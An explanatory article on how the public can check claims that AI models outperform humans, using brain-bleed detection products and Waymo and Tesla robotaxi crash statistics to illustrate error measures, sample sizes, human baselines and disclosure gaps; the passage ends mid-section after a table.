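# Whether the public can verify that a machine-learning model is more reliable than people

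## Three claims that "more reliable than humans" can make

A machine-learning model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that someone wrote. Such models read medical scans, drive taxis, score defendants' risk of reoffending and write mathematical proofs. A model's reliability is how often it gives an acceptable result over a stated set of cases and conditions. Developers and some independent researchers report that certain models are now more reliable than people.

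Whether an outsider can check such a report depends on what it means. "More reliable than humans" can stand for any of three claims:

- Claim A: over a defined set of cases, models of this kind err less often than a defined group of people.
- Claim B: this version of the model, the one in use here and now, errs less often than those people.
- Claim C: the answer that the model has just given, about this one case, is right.

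Most published comparisons address claim A. A hospital deciding whether to buy a product needs to know whether claim B is true, and a patient being scanned mostly cares about claim C. Even excellent evidence for A can leave B uncertain, and B can be true even if the model's answer in a particular case is wrong.

### Measuring errors

Comparing a model with people requires ground truth, a record of what was really the case. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, tested three products designed to detect bleeding inside the skull on 3,902 emergency head scans from a Stockholm hospital. Radiologists reviewed every scan that any person or product had flagged and confirmed a bleed in 176, or 4.5% of all the scans. Nobody rechecked the 3,517 scans that no person or product had flagged, so if they all missed a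 bleed, their answers would count as correct.

The simplest measure is the aggregate error rate, the share of all cases that a model or a group of people gets wrong. It is misleading when what they are looking for is rare. A program that answered "no bleed" to every Stockholm scan would have an error rate of only 4.5%, but it would miss every patient with a bleed. Vandenburgh (2023) makes the same point in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, a philosophical paper on trust in such models. If 2% of patients have a disease, a model that hardly ever reports it will nearly always be right. Researchers therefore count missed cases and false alarms separately.

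A measured rate is also only an estimate. *Confidence intervals*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives an example in which four of 20 items are defective. The measured rate is 20%, but the data are consistent with any true rate from about 7% to 40%.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Share of all cases that come out wrong | 3 wrong answers in 100 cases: 3% |
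| Sensitivity | Share of the real positives that a reader or model flags | The best Stockholm product flagged 159 of 176 bleeds: 90.3% |
| Specificity | Share of the real negatives that a reader or model clears | The same product cleared 3,687 of 3,726 scans without a bleed: 99.0% |
| Confidence interval | Range of true rates reasonably compatible with the data | For that 90.3% sensitivity, 85.0% to 94.3% |
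| Calibration | Agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies | Of 100 tumours given an 80% chance of being malignant, about 80 are |
| Discrimination | How well scores rank true cases above false ones | A malignant tumour usually gets a higher score than a benign one |
| Distribution shift | Difference between the cases in the test and the cases in use | A product tested on adults starts to receive children's scans |

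Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse, but a model can have one without the other. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. On 894 women its AUROC, a standard measure of discrimination, was 0.91. This means that, given one malignant and one benign tumour at random, ADNEX scores the malignant one higher 91% of the time (chance would be 50%). If all its probabilities were divided by 100, the ranking and therefore the AUROC would stay the same, but a woman who almost certainly has cancer would get a figure below 1%.

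That would matter because surgeons act on the estimated risk. Doctors often recommend advanced surgery when it is 10% or higher, which means accepting nine unnecessary advanced operations for each malignant tumour treated. Such an operating threshold is a medical judgement about which error is worse. Lowering it makes the same model miss fewer cancers but raise more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse, so whether the model makes fewer errors than people can depend on the threshold chosen.

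### From a kind of model to one model

Suppose ten models are on sale for some task. Nine err on 2% of cases and one errs on 12%, so their average error rate is 3%. People err on 5%, so claim A is true of the ten as a group. But anyone using the tenth model has one that errs more than twice as often as a person, and they couldn't tell this from the average.

The Stockholm products varied in much the same way. Their sensitivities were 61%, 64% and 90%, against 86% for the first human reader (usually a trainee on call) and 95.5% for the specialist who reread the scan within a few days. Error rates calculated from the counts in Järlevi and colleagues, combining missed bleeds and false alarms, were 4.4%, 4.0% and 1.4% for the products and 1.2% and 0.6% for the two sets of human readers. On this measure people beat all three products, and the worst product barely improved on answering "no bleed"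 every time. All three had US clearance and a European CE mark. The study covered one hospital with one make of scanner, and the ranking might differ elsewhere, so the Stockholm team recommends local testing before use.

How much local testing would settle the matter? NIST's *Sample sizes required* gives a formula for testing one error rate against a fixed benchmark:

$$\text{cases needed} = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{h(1-h)} + 0.84\sqrt{m(1-m)}}{|h-m|}\right)^2$$

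h is the human error rate, m is the model's true error rate, and the denominator is the gap between them. The multipliers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to 95% confidence and 80% power. This means that a model exactly as good as people has a 5% chance of looking different from them, and that the test detects a real gap of the stated size 80% of the time.

If humans have an error rate of 5% and the model's true error rate is 12%, the top of the fraction is about 0.70 and the gap is 0.07. The quotient is 10, and its square is 100 labelled cases. If the model's true rate is 4%, the top is about 0.59 and the gap is 0.01, which gives about 3,500 cases. A model at 2% needs about 330. Confirming that the slightly better model is better therefore takes about 35 times as many cases as catching the bad one. In practice it takes even more, because the formula treats the human rate of 5% as known exactly,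 and that rate also has to be measured.

The rarer a condition is, the more scans a tester needs to collect. To show that a product misses 4% of bleeds while people miss 5%, a tester needs about 3,500 scans that contain a bleed. In Stockholm, where 4.5% of scans contain one, the tester would have to collect about 78,000 scans.

Few makers publish tests on that scale. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, reviewed the public summaries of 691 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by July 2023. Fewer than half of the summaries gave a sample size, and the median among those was 300. A test of 300 cases is large enough to identify a model that errs 12% of the time, but very likely too small to distinguish a 4% error rate from a 5% one.

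A test of Claim B also applies only to the version tested, because an update can change the error rate. Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, only 16.7% came with a published plan for later changes, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

A model's surroundings can also change while its software stays the same. Vandenburgh describes a model that detects Covid-19 from chest X-rays and performs very well in testing. The healthy and infected X-rays came from two different collections, and the model had partly learned to tell the collections apart using clues such as the blank space above a patient's shoulders. At a new hospital those clues can be missing, and the model can lose its accuracy.

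### From one model to one answer

Suppose a single model that has passed its test makes 3,000 errors in 100,000 cases, a rate of 3%, while people make 5,000. Among those cases is a subgroup of 2,000, perhaps patients with an unusual anatomy, on whom the model errs 40% of the time and people still err 5% of the time. The model therefore makes 800 errors in the subgroup, and people make 100. The model's overall error rate is still low because it errs on only 2.2% of the other 98,000 cases. Claim B is true of this model, even though a member of the subgroup would do far better with a person.

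A respectable test could easily miss this. A random sample of 3,500 cases would contain about 70 from the subgroup, with about 28 errors among them and 77 among the rest. Unless the tester records who belongs to the subgroup and checks its error rate separately, the test will show only the overall error rate of 3%. Only 8.7% of the summaries that Lin and colleagues read reported any assessment of bias between groups.

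Shahbazi and Asudeh (2022), in *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions*, explain why such pockets arise. Training adjusts a model to keep its average error low over the training data, so any resulting guarantee applies to the average. Cases unlike most of the data, such as members of a small minority, hardly affect that average, so the model can do badly on them and still score well. Shahbazi and Asudeh propose attaching a warning to a case when the data contain few similar examples or when the similar examples disagree. Such a warning is a per-case signal, meaning information available at the time of the decision about how likely that one output is to be wrong.

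People also have weak spots, but often different ones. *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists* compares two products with two radiologists at finding lung nodules in 102 patients. The radiologists had trouble with faint, hazy nodules, while the products did poorly on patients with several nodules, central locations and large masses. In Stockholm, the best product caught 17 of the 24 bleeds that the first reader missed, but missed ten that the first reader caught.

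Knowing a person's subgroup gives a better estimate of whether the model is right about them, but doesn't establish that it is. Vandenburgh compares this to a court case in which a bus has caused a crash and one company runs 80% of the buses in town. Blaming that company would be right four times in five, yet most people think the figure alone doesn't justify making it pay, because it has no connection with this particular crash. Vandenburgh thinks users should believe an output only when they are in a position to know it is correct, which requires that it could not easily have been wrong. The philosophers he argues against hold that a good record in the place of use is enough justification. They seem right about many decisions, since doctors routinely treat on probabilities. But a doctor needs the probability for the particular patient, which may be far from the model's average.

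A language model can answer the same question well one day and badly the next. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, gave 15 models the same tasks five times and found that models able to solve a task often failed it on another attempt. They also point out that an accuracy figure cannot distinguish a model that always fails on certain recognisable tasks from one that fails at random just as often. Users can learn to avoid only the first model's failures, because they can't predict the second's.

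### Which humans?

The other half of the comparison is the human baseline, which consists of particular people working under particular conditions. Some are far harder to beat than others. Stockholm's first readers missed nearly 14% of bleeds, while drivers hardly ever make a fatal mistake. *Humans are very reliable agents* (alyssavance, 2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, roughly estimates that drivers in the United States make one fatal error in 10 billion decisions, based on about one death per 100 million miles and perhaps 100 decisions per mile.

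Commenters on alyssavance's post objected that drivers correct most mistakes before they cause harm, that the average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and that road and vehicle engineers deserve some of the credit. The figure also depends on a guess about how many decisions a driver makes per mile. If the guess were one, the figure would be one in 100 million, even though the driving would be the same. It therefore gives only a sense of scale, and crash comparisons, such as those for Waymo's driverless taxis, count events per mile instead. The scale still matters for verification, because a few thousand cases can test a model against a 5% error rate but are far too few to test it against an event that happens once in 100 million miles.

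Even for a single task, "human" can mean several things. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, doing the same tasks under the same conditions as the model. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill at planning experiments, uses the best attempt by at least two experts. The experts were paid to read up on the field and were not allowed to use AI to design experiments. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), two people attempted each task and could use an AI coding assistant. A model could do much better than the sample of adults and still do worse than the experts.

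Medical studies have the same problem. In *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists and state-of-the-art commercial AI*, a product for reading animal X-rays was more accurate than the median radiologist and not significantly different from the best one. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, radiologists missed 12 brain bleeds and the AI services missed 45, but the radiologists had seen the AI's results first, so the comparison is weak evidence of how doctors perform unaided. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, calls for developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them and how much time they had. Readers need those details to know whom the model outperformed and under what conditions.

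### Who the public is, and what it can see

The public here means everyone outside the maker who has a stake in the claim, including officials who act for them. Their views of a system differ considerably.

| Who | What they can normally see |
|---|---|
| Users, such as a doctor or a chatbot's customer | Outputs on their own cases, and sometimes how those cases turned out |
| People affected, such as a patient or a defendant | At most the output about themselves |
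| Journalists | Published test results, public records, and any outputs they can collect |
| Academics | The same, plus outcome data if a hospital or agency shares them; the model itself only if its maker releases it |
| Regulators | Test results that makers submit, and incident reports, some of them confidential |

*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) separates three things a tester has to do: draw cases, run the model on them and score the outputs. An outsider can often do only one or two of these. A journalist can put thousands of questions to a chatbot but may have no authoritative answers to score its outputs against. A hospital knows how its patients fared but may be unable to run last year's version of a product on their cases.

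Little evidence about AI medical devices is published in the United States. Lin and colleagues found that 24% of the summaries they read gave a sensitivity and 22% a specificity, and that makers had put test data online for 11.4% of the devices. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices authorised by December 2025 to a registered trial. Three of those trials measured something that matters directly to patients, such as deaths. The search relied largely on trial numbers in the FDA's own summaries, so it may have missed some trials. Abulibdeh and colleagues also note that the FDA does some monitoring out of public view, so a device with no published evidence may still have been scrutinised, though patients and hospitals cannot judge how much.

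The Stockholm researchers had better access than most. They chose the scans and scored the results. But the makers received the scans and sent back the outputs, so the researchers had to trust that these came from the version hospitals buy. Two of the three makers also asked for anonymity. The exception was Aidoc, whose product did best. Järlevi and colleagues report that two products on the market missed more than a third of bleeds, but a doctor who uses a product other than Aidoc's has no way to find out whether hers is one of them.

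## Waymo's crash record compared with human drivers

Waymo, a driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes far more about its errors than the makers of those medical products do. Its website compares its crashes with those of human drivers and offers the underlying data for download. The latest figures, which Waymo announced on 24 September 2026, cover the 271.3 million miles that its cars had driven with nobody behind the wheel by the end of June. They drove those miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports that its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury, and 82% fewer with any injury, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

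Each percentage is calculated from four numbers: Waymo's crashes, Waymo's miles, human crashes and human miles. An outsider can check some of these much better than others.

### Where the four numbers come from

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, has required Waymo and other companies to report crashes of their automated vehicles under its Standing General Order. NHTSA publishes the reports, and Waymo lists the federal report number of each crash it counts, so researchers can check whether Waymo's totals leave out any crashes in the federal file. A crash that Waymo never reported would be missing from both, but a company that hides a crash risks enforcement action. In 2024 NHTSA imposed a consent order on Cruise, formerly Waymo's main rival, for failing to fully report a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian.

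No federal rule requires companies to report their mileage. Waymo does so voluntarily, and outsiders largely have to trust its figures. An inflated total would make the cars look safer than they are, but it would have to be more than five times the true mileage for their actual injury-crash rate to be as high as human drivers'.

For human drivers, Waymo takes crash counts from state databases of police reports and miles driven from official traffic estimates. It includes only data for passenger vehicles on non-freeway roads in the areas where it operates.

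The company reports and the police reports don't cover the same events. The Standing General Order originally applied to contact that caused any damage. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph, and few drivers would call the police about that. In June 2025 NHTSA introduced a threshold of $1,000 in damage for crashes without injuries. But Waymo (2025) explains in its release notes that a company must still report crashes below that threshold if its car was the only vehicle involved or struck something. No records of human drivers' crashes are collected under that rule, so Waymo has stopped comparing minor crashes and concentrates on crashes with an injury or an inflated airbag, which companies must always report.

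### Adjusting the human figure

NHTSA estimates that drivers do not report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so every 68 on record represent about 100. Waymo therefore raises the human rate for injury crashes by almost half. It does not correct the human rates for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which if anything favours the human drivers.

The 32% is a national estimate that combines police records, insurance data and a telephone survey. Waymo acknowledges that it has no good confidence interval for the estimate and that the true share may vary by city. Without any correction, Waymo's 82% advantage on injury crashes would shrink to about 74%. Waymo's claim in the September announcement that at least 841 people avoided injury is more fragile. It assumes one injured person for each crash avoided, and without the correction it would fall to about 510.

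The comparison also depends on where the cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles in the centre of a city and 2 in its suburbs. If people do 10% of their driving in the centre, the human rate for the whole city is 2.4. A robotaxi fleet might do 60% of its driving in the centre, and people who split their driving the same way would have a rate of 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.4. If the fleet's own rate is 3, that is 25% higher than the citywide human rate but 32% lower than the human rate for the fleet's mix of locations.

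To calculate its human benchmark, Waymo divides each city into small map cells and weights the human crash rate in each cell by the miles its own cars drive there. It publishes the mileage for each cell, so others can repeat the calculation. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but Waymo can't make the same adjustment for time of day because the official human mileage is an annual average.

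A robotaxi company's crash rate should also be compared with the number of human-driven vehicles that crash per mile, rather than the number of crashes per mile. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 crashes per 100 miles, even though each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. If a robotaxi drives 100 miles and collides with somebody else's car, its company records one crash in 100 miles, because the other car's miles aren't in the company's total. Compared with 0.5, the robotaxi looks twice as dangerous as the human drivers, although its record is the same as theirs. In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so using the first figure would make human drivers look much safer by comparison than they were.

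### The results through June 2026

After these adjustments, Waymo can estimate how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same miles. It publishes each reduction as both a percentage and a number of crashes, so readers can calculate the two crash counts. For example, if a reduction of 94.8% equals 55 fewer serious-injury crashes, human drivers would have had 58 and Waymo had 3.

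| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected of people | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The intervals here treat the human benchmark as exact. The one for serious injuries is simple enough to work out by hand. If crashes are rare and independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution:

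$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}$$

P(k) is the probability of seeing exactly k crashes, and λ is the average number of crashes Waymo's cars would have if they could drive the same miles many times. There would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing three crashes or fewer if λ were 8.77, and the same chance of seeing three or more if λ were 0.62. The 95% interval for λ therefore runs from 0.62 to 8.77. Dividing these limits by the 58 crashes expected of human drivers gives 1% to 15% of the human rate, a reduction of 85% to 99%.

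Treating the benchmark as exact causes little statistical error, because it is based on billions of miles of human driving. Mistakes in the adjustments are a bigger concern, and more miles won't remove them.

The count of three could also rise. Waymo counts an injury as serious only if the police recorded it as serious, and it marks a crash as "unknown" until it obtains the police report. The Waymo release for the period to March 2026 also implies three serious crashes, so Waymo added none over the next 51 million miles, in which people would have had about eight. Late police reports may partly explain this. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 90%, with an interval of 77% to 96%. This category includes deaths because Waymo has driven too few miles to test them separately.

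Waymo's advantage over human drivers is much larger at intersections than in rear-end collisions. At intersections, its cars had 15 injury crashes where people would have had 404. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes where people would have had 169. Rear-end collisions make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

In most Waymo crashes that cause an injury or inflate an airbag, another vehicle probably hits the Waymo from behind. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 such driverless crashes between August 2025 and March 2026. The Waymo was rear-ended in 48 of them, and somebody ran into it in another way in 24 more. Fault was mixed or unclear in four. These counts rely on Waymo's own descriptions of the crashes, although the company would take a risk by filing false reports with a regulator.

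### The insurers' study

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Its method of correcting for under-reporting was the opposite of Waymo's. The researchers left the police records of human drivers' crashes unadjusted and removed from the robotaxi records any crash that an ordinary driver would not have reported.

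The researchers began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates or updates, and merging them left 977 incidents. The researchers dropped 239 that happened off public roads or while a person was driving, or that weren't crashes, such as a parking-gate arm hitting a car. They also dropped two that had no usable description, which left 736 crashes involving Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies.

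The researchers then read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They ignored the cost of damaged sensors, which ordinary cars don't have. When no two of the three researchers agreed, they discussed the case. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and to be cautious they counted both. Of these 159 crashes, 89 involved a Waymo, and in 64 of those the Waymo had no driver.

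Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million driverless miles in this period. Human drivers' rate was 4.06, based on about 900,000 crashed vehicles in 222 billion miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% fewer |
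| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% more |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% fewer |

(Rates are per million miles. The paper gives 3% for Austin and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the press release, gives 4%, which is what the unrounded rates produce.)

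The Austin result is very uncertain because it is based on two crashes. The data are compatible with anything from 87% fewer crashes than human drivers to almost four times as many. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84% fewer injury crashes.

The driverless Waymos had 372 crashes before the researchers sorted them, or about 7.4 per million miles, which is roughly 80% more than the police-reported rate for people. Someone who divided the federal crash reports by Waymo's mileage would conclude that the cars are much worse than human drivers. So the IIHS result depends on a subjective judgement that 308 of those crashes were trivial. But the researchers would have to be wrong about 139 of the 308 for Waymo's crash rate to match the human rate, and their judgements look sensible. Across all companies, the reports mentioned police involvement in 16% of the crashes that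 the researchers set aside and 68% of those they considered definitely reportable.

IIHS found a reduction of 68% and Waymo reports 82%, mainly because the two percentages describe different crashes. Waymo's is for crashes with an injury, while IIHS counted every crash that a person would report, and most of those hurt nobody. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found 81% fewer in the IIHS study. They had only 14 such crashes, but their result almost matches Waymo's, even though Waymo corrected the human figures for under-reporting and IIHS didn't.

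The two benchmarks for human drivers match less well within San Francisco, where Waymo's is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and IIHS's is 1.27. The 32% correction explains a factor of only about 1.5 in this roughly fivefold difference. Much of the rest probably comes from location, since IIHS used the wider urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives more weight to the districts its cars serve. Waymo's cars had 76% fewer injury crashes than even the lower benchmark.

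Incomplete police records may also partly explain why the reduction for all San Francisco crashes is only 35%. Waymo's release notes state that California police data miss many crashes that only damage property. The IIHS data are consistent with this, since 53% of recorded human crashes in San Francisco involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix. Part of that gap comes instead from the states' different thresholds for reporting damage, which are $1,000 in California and $300 in Arizona. If minor human crashes are missing from the San Francisco records, the comparison understates the human crash rate and therefore Waymo's advantage.

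IIHS chose its own method and data on human drivers, so its study is good evidence that Waymo didn't create its advantage by picking a convenient benchmark. The study is weaker evidence that the crash and mileage figures are accurate, because IIHS used crash reports that Waymo filed and mileage that Waymo published.

Insurance claims are a partly separate record, since people who blame a car for injury or damage have a financial reason to come forward. Waymo cites two studies of its claims, conducted with the reinsurer Swiss Re. The first covered 3.8 million miles and found that property-damage claims were 76% less frequent than for human drivers, with no bodily-injury claims. The second covered 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims. Waymo's staff helped write both studies, so the studies aren't fully independent either.

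### Objections to the comparison

Waymo's cars mostly drive on slow city streets, where collisions tend to do less harm. In the IIHS data, 48% of their crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's weighting by map cell partly corrects for this by comparing the cars with people driving in the same neighbourhoods. But a neighbourhood can contain both quiet streets and fast main roads, and Teoh and colleagues had no data on mileage by speed limit to separate them. Slow streets may well account for part of the fall in serious injuries, but they seem a poor explanation for a 96% fall in injury crashes at intersections.

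Both comparisons leave out freeway miles and freeway crashes for people and for Waymo, so the omission doesn't favour either side. Waymo has started driving on freeways but has too few miles there for a statistical comparison, so its 82% figure doesn't apply to trips that include a freeway.

Waymo's method can also miss crashes that its cars contribute to. Understanding AI describes an October 2025 incident in which a Waymo took a wrong route onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in a traffic lane. A car steering around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Nothing touched the Waymo. Waymo counts only crashes in which something hits its car, even on ordinary streets, because police databases leave out vehicles that were not hit. The same rule applies to people and robotaxis, but robotaxis may be more likely to stop in strange places.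 If so, the comparison leaves out some of the harm they cause.

To test whether Waymo's cars are safer only because they are new, the second Swiss Re study compared them with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo still had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer bodily-injury claims, so the age of the vehicles explains little of the difference.

Robotaxis also drive many miles empty, when there are no occupants who could be injured. Of the 64 driverless Waymos in the IIHS study, 31 had no occupants. Only 19% of the crashes involving an empty Waymo were recorded as worse than property damage, compared with 45% of those involving an occupied one. The injury figures therefore probably overstate Waymo's safety somewhat. But airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%.

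### Which human driver?

Since the human average includes drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers, a sober, attentive passenger may reasonably ask whether Waymo drives better than she does.

Waymo argues that comparing its cars with the average human driver shows what happens when they replace the driving that people actually do. Teoh and colleagues agree that this is a legitimate question, but add that beating the average doesn't make a car "safe" and that how well a human *could* drive is also a legitimate question. The second question is much harder to answer with crash rates. Police reports sometimes record that a driver was drunk, but nobody records how many miles people drive sober, so a crash rate for sober drivers can't be calculated.

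According to the published figures, Waymo's injury-crash rate is about 18% of the human average, so careful drivers would have to be more than five times safer than the average driver to beat it. On IIHS's broader measure, where Waymo's rate is 32% of the average, they would have to be just over three times safer. Some drivers may be that safe, but they can't be identified from this comparison.

For its own testing, Waymo uses a stricter standard called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"), a computer model of how a sober driver who is already looking at the danger would respond. Kusano and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles*, explain that Waymo fitted the model to human near-crashes in which the driver was watching the hazard. Waymo can compare its software with NIEON in simulated conflicts. It can't calculate a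 crash rate for NIEON on real roads, because every real driver looks away occasionally. An outsider would need access to the simulator to repeat the test, but could repeat the average-driver comparison with only a spreadsheet.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Act became law in May 2024, but much of it can't take effect without further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. The legal standard is more demanding than the average driver, because the average includes drunk drivers, but less demanding than NIEON, Waymo's model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict, because even careful drivers look away to check their mirrors. Waymo plans to operate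 in London, and its American record will be relevant there, but judging whether it meets the British standard would also require an estimate of how often careful and competent drivers crash.

### Companies that publish less

IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies didn't publish usable mileage. Its researchers identified ten Zoox crashes that a person would have reported to the police. Ten such crashes would be about two and a half times the human rate if Zoox's cars had driven 1 million miles, but a quarter of it if they had driven 10 million. Readers can't tell from the federal crash reports which rate is closer to Zoox's.

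Without mileage data, outsiders can still study what kinds of crashes a company has. The IIHS researchers thought that the company's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 22% of Cruise's reportable driverless crashes and 16% of Waymo's. But a company could have a low percentage because other drivers hit its cars very often, so these percentages don't show whose cars are safer.

Tesla, which launched a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, long disclosed even less. It asked NHTSA to black out the descriptions in its crash reports as confidential business information. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* could therefore report the number of crashes, including two with minor injuries, but not a crash rate. The descriptions became public in May 2026 and showed that a remote employee had been driving the car in at least two crashes,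 according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

In July 2026 Tesla announced 380,000 miles without a human supervisor and "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Outsiders could learn little from the second claim, since Tesla could decide what was notable. In October Tesla published its driverless mileage by city. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* gives a total of 3.1 million miles between 22 January and 18 October 2026, about two thirds of them in Austin. Tesla reports no injuries and no inflated airbags on those miles, and estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes and 4.1 airbag crashes.

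Those numbers allow a rough test. When the count is zero, the upper end of the 95% Poisson interval is 3.7. If Tesla's reports and human estimates are right, its cars therefore have at least 59% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but perhaps only 10% fewer airbag crashes. Tesla's human estimate for injuries is about 2.9 crashes per million miles, which is close to Waymo's benchmark of 3.25 for Austin, so it doesn't look inflated. Tesla also reports that its cars hit no pedestrians or cyclists, but it expected human drivers to hit only about 0.5 on average over that distance, so average drivers would probably have hit none either.

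Tesla's evidence is therefore promising but much thinner than Waymo's, which covers almost 90 times as many miles. The gap may narrow, since Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, puts Waymo's weekly mileage at only seven times Tesla's. Tesla's minor crashes may also deserve attention. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a critical blog post on the federal reports released in November, calculates that Tesla's robotaxi crashes have grown faster than its mileage and counts five interventions by remote operators. These findings are consistent with a record of zero injuries, but remote driving makes it harder to know how much of that record is due to the software.

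Tesla's October figures leave out the San Francisco Bay Area, where its cars still carry safety drivers. Clubic's *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027* says this is because Tesla is unwilling to give its data to California's vehicle regulator.

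## Rare crashes and changing software: what mileage cannot settle

Waymo has driven enough miles to show that its cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, because people have several such crashes in every million miles. Deaths are hundreds of times rarer, so comparing death rates takes a much longer record. Waymo also keeps changing its software, so many of the miles in its record come from versions no longer on the road.

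### What a record without failures shows

Suppose a car has a probability p of a fatal failure in any one mile, and that the miles are independent. Its probability of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees a clean record can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of p that would make such a record less than 5% likely. The limit is where

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

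After n miles with no failures, then, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. (The limit of 3.7 for Tesla's robotaxis was higher because it belongs to a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end instead of 5% at one.)

Waymo's records in Los Angeles and Atlanta show that having no serious-injury crashes is stronger evidence of safety when the cars have driven more miles. In Los Angeles, its cars had none in 67 million miles, over which human drivers would have had 11, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). When no crashes occur, the 95% upper limit on the expected number is about three. That is 27% of 11, so we can be 95% confident that Waymo's rate there is at least 73% lower than human drivers'. In Atlanta, its cars also had none, but they had driven only 8.6 million miles, over which people would have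 had about 1.9. Because three is over 50% more than 1.9, the Atlanta record is compatible with cars that are over 50% worse than people.

### How many miles deaths require

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, a US research institute, applied this rule to deaths. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A fleet that drove that far without a death would have shown only that it was no worse than people. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover the distance.

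Showing an improvement takes longer, because a tester has to tell two low rates apart:

$$\text{miles needed} = m\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{h-m}\right)^2$$

As before, h is the human rate and m is the true rate of the system being tested, but both are now in deaths per mile. The test again uses 95% confidence and 80% power, but it is now one-sided. If the cars are 20% better than people, m is 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles and the test requires about 11 billion miles. If they are 5% better, it requires 215 billion.

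| What the tester wants to show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than people, with no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| 20% better than people | 11 billion | 161 million |

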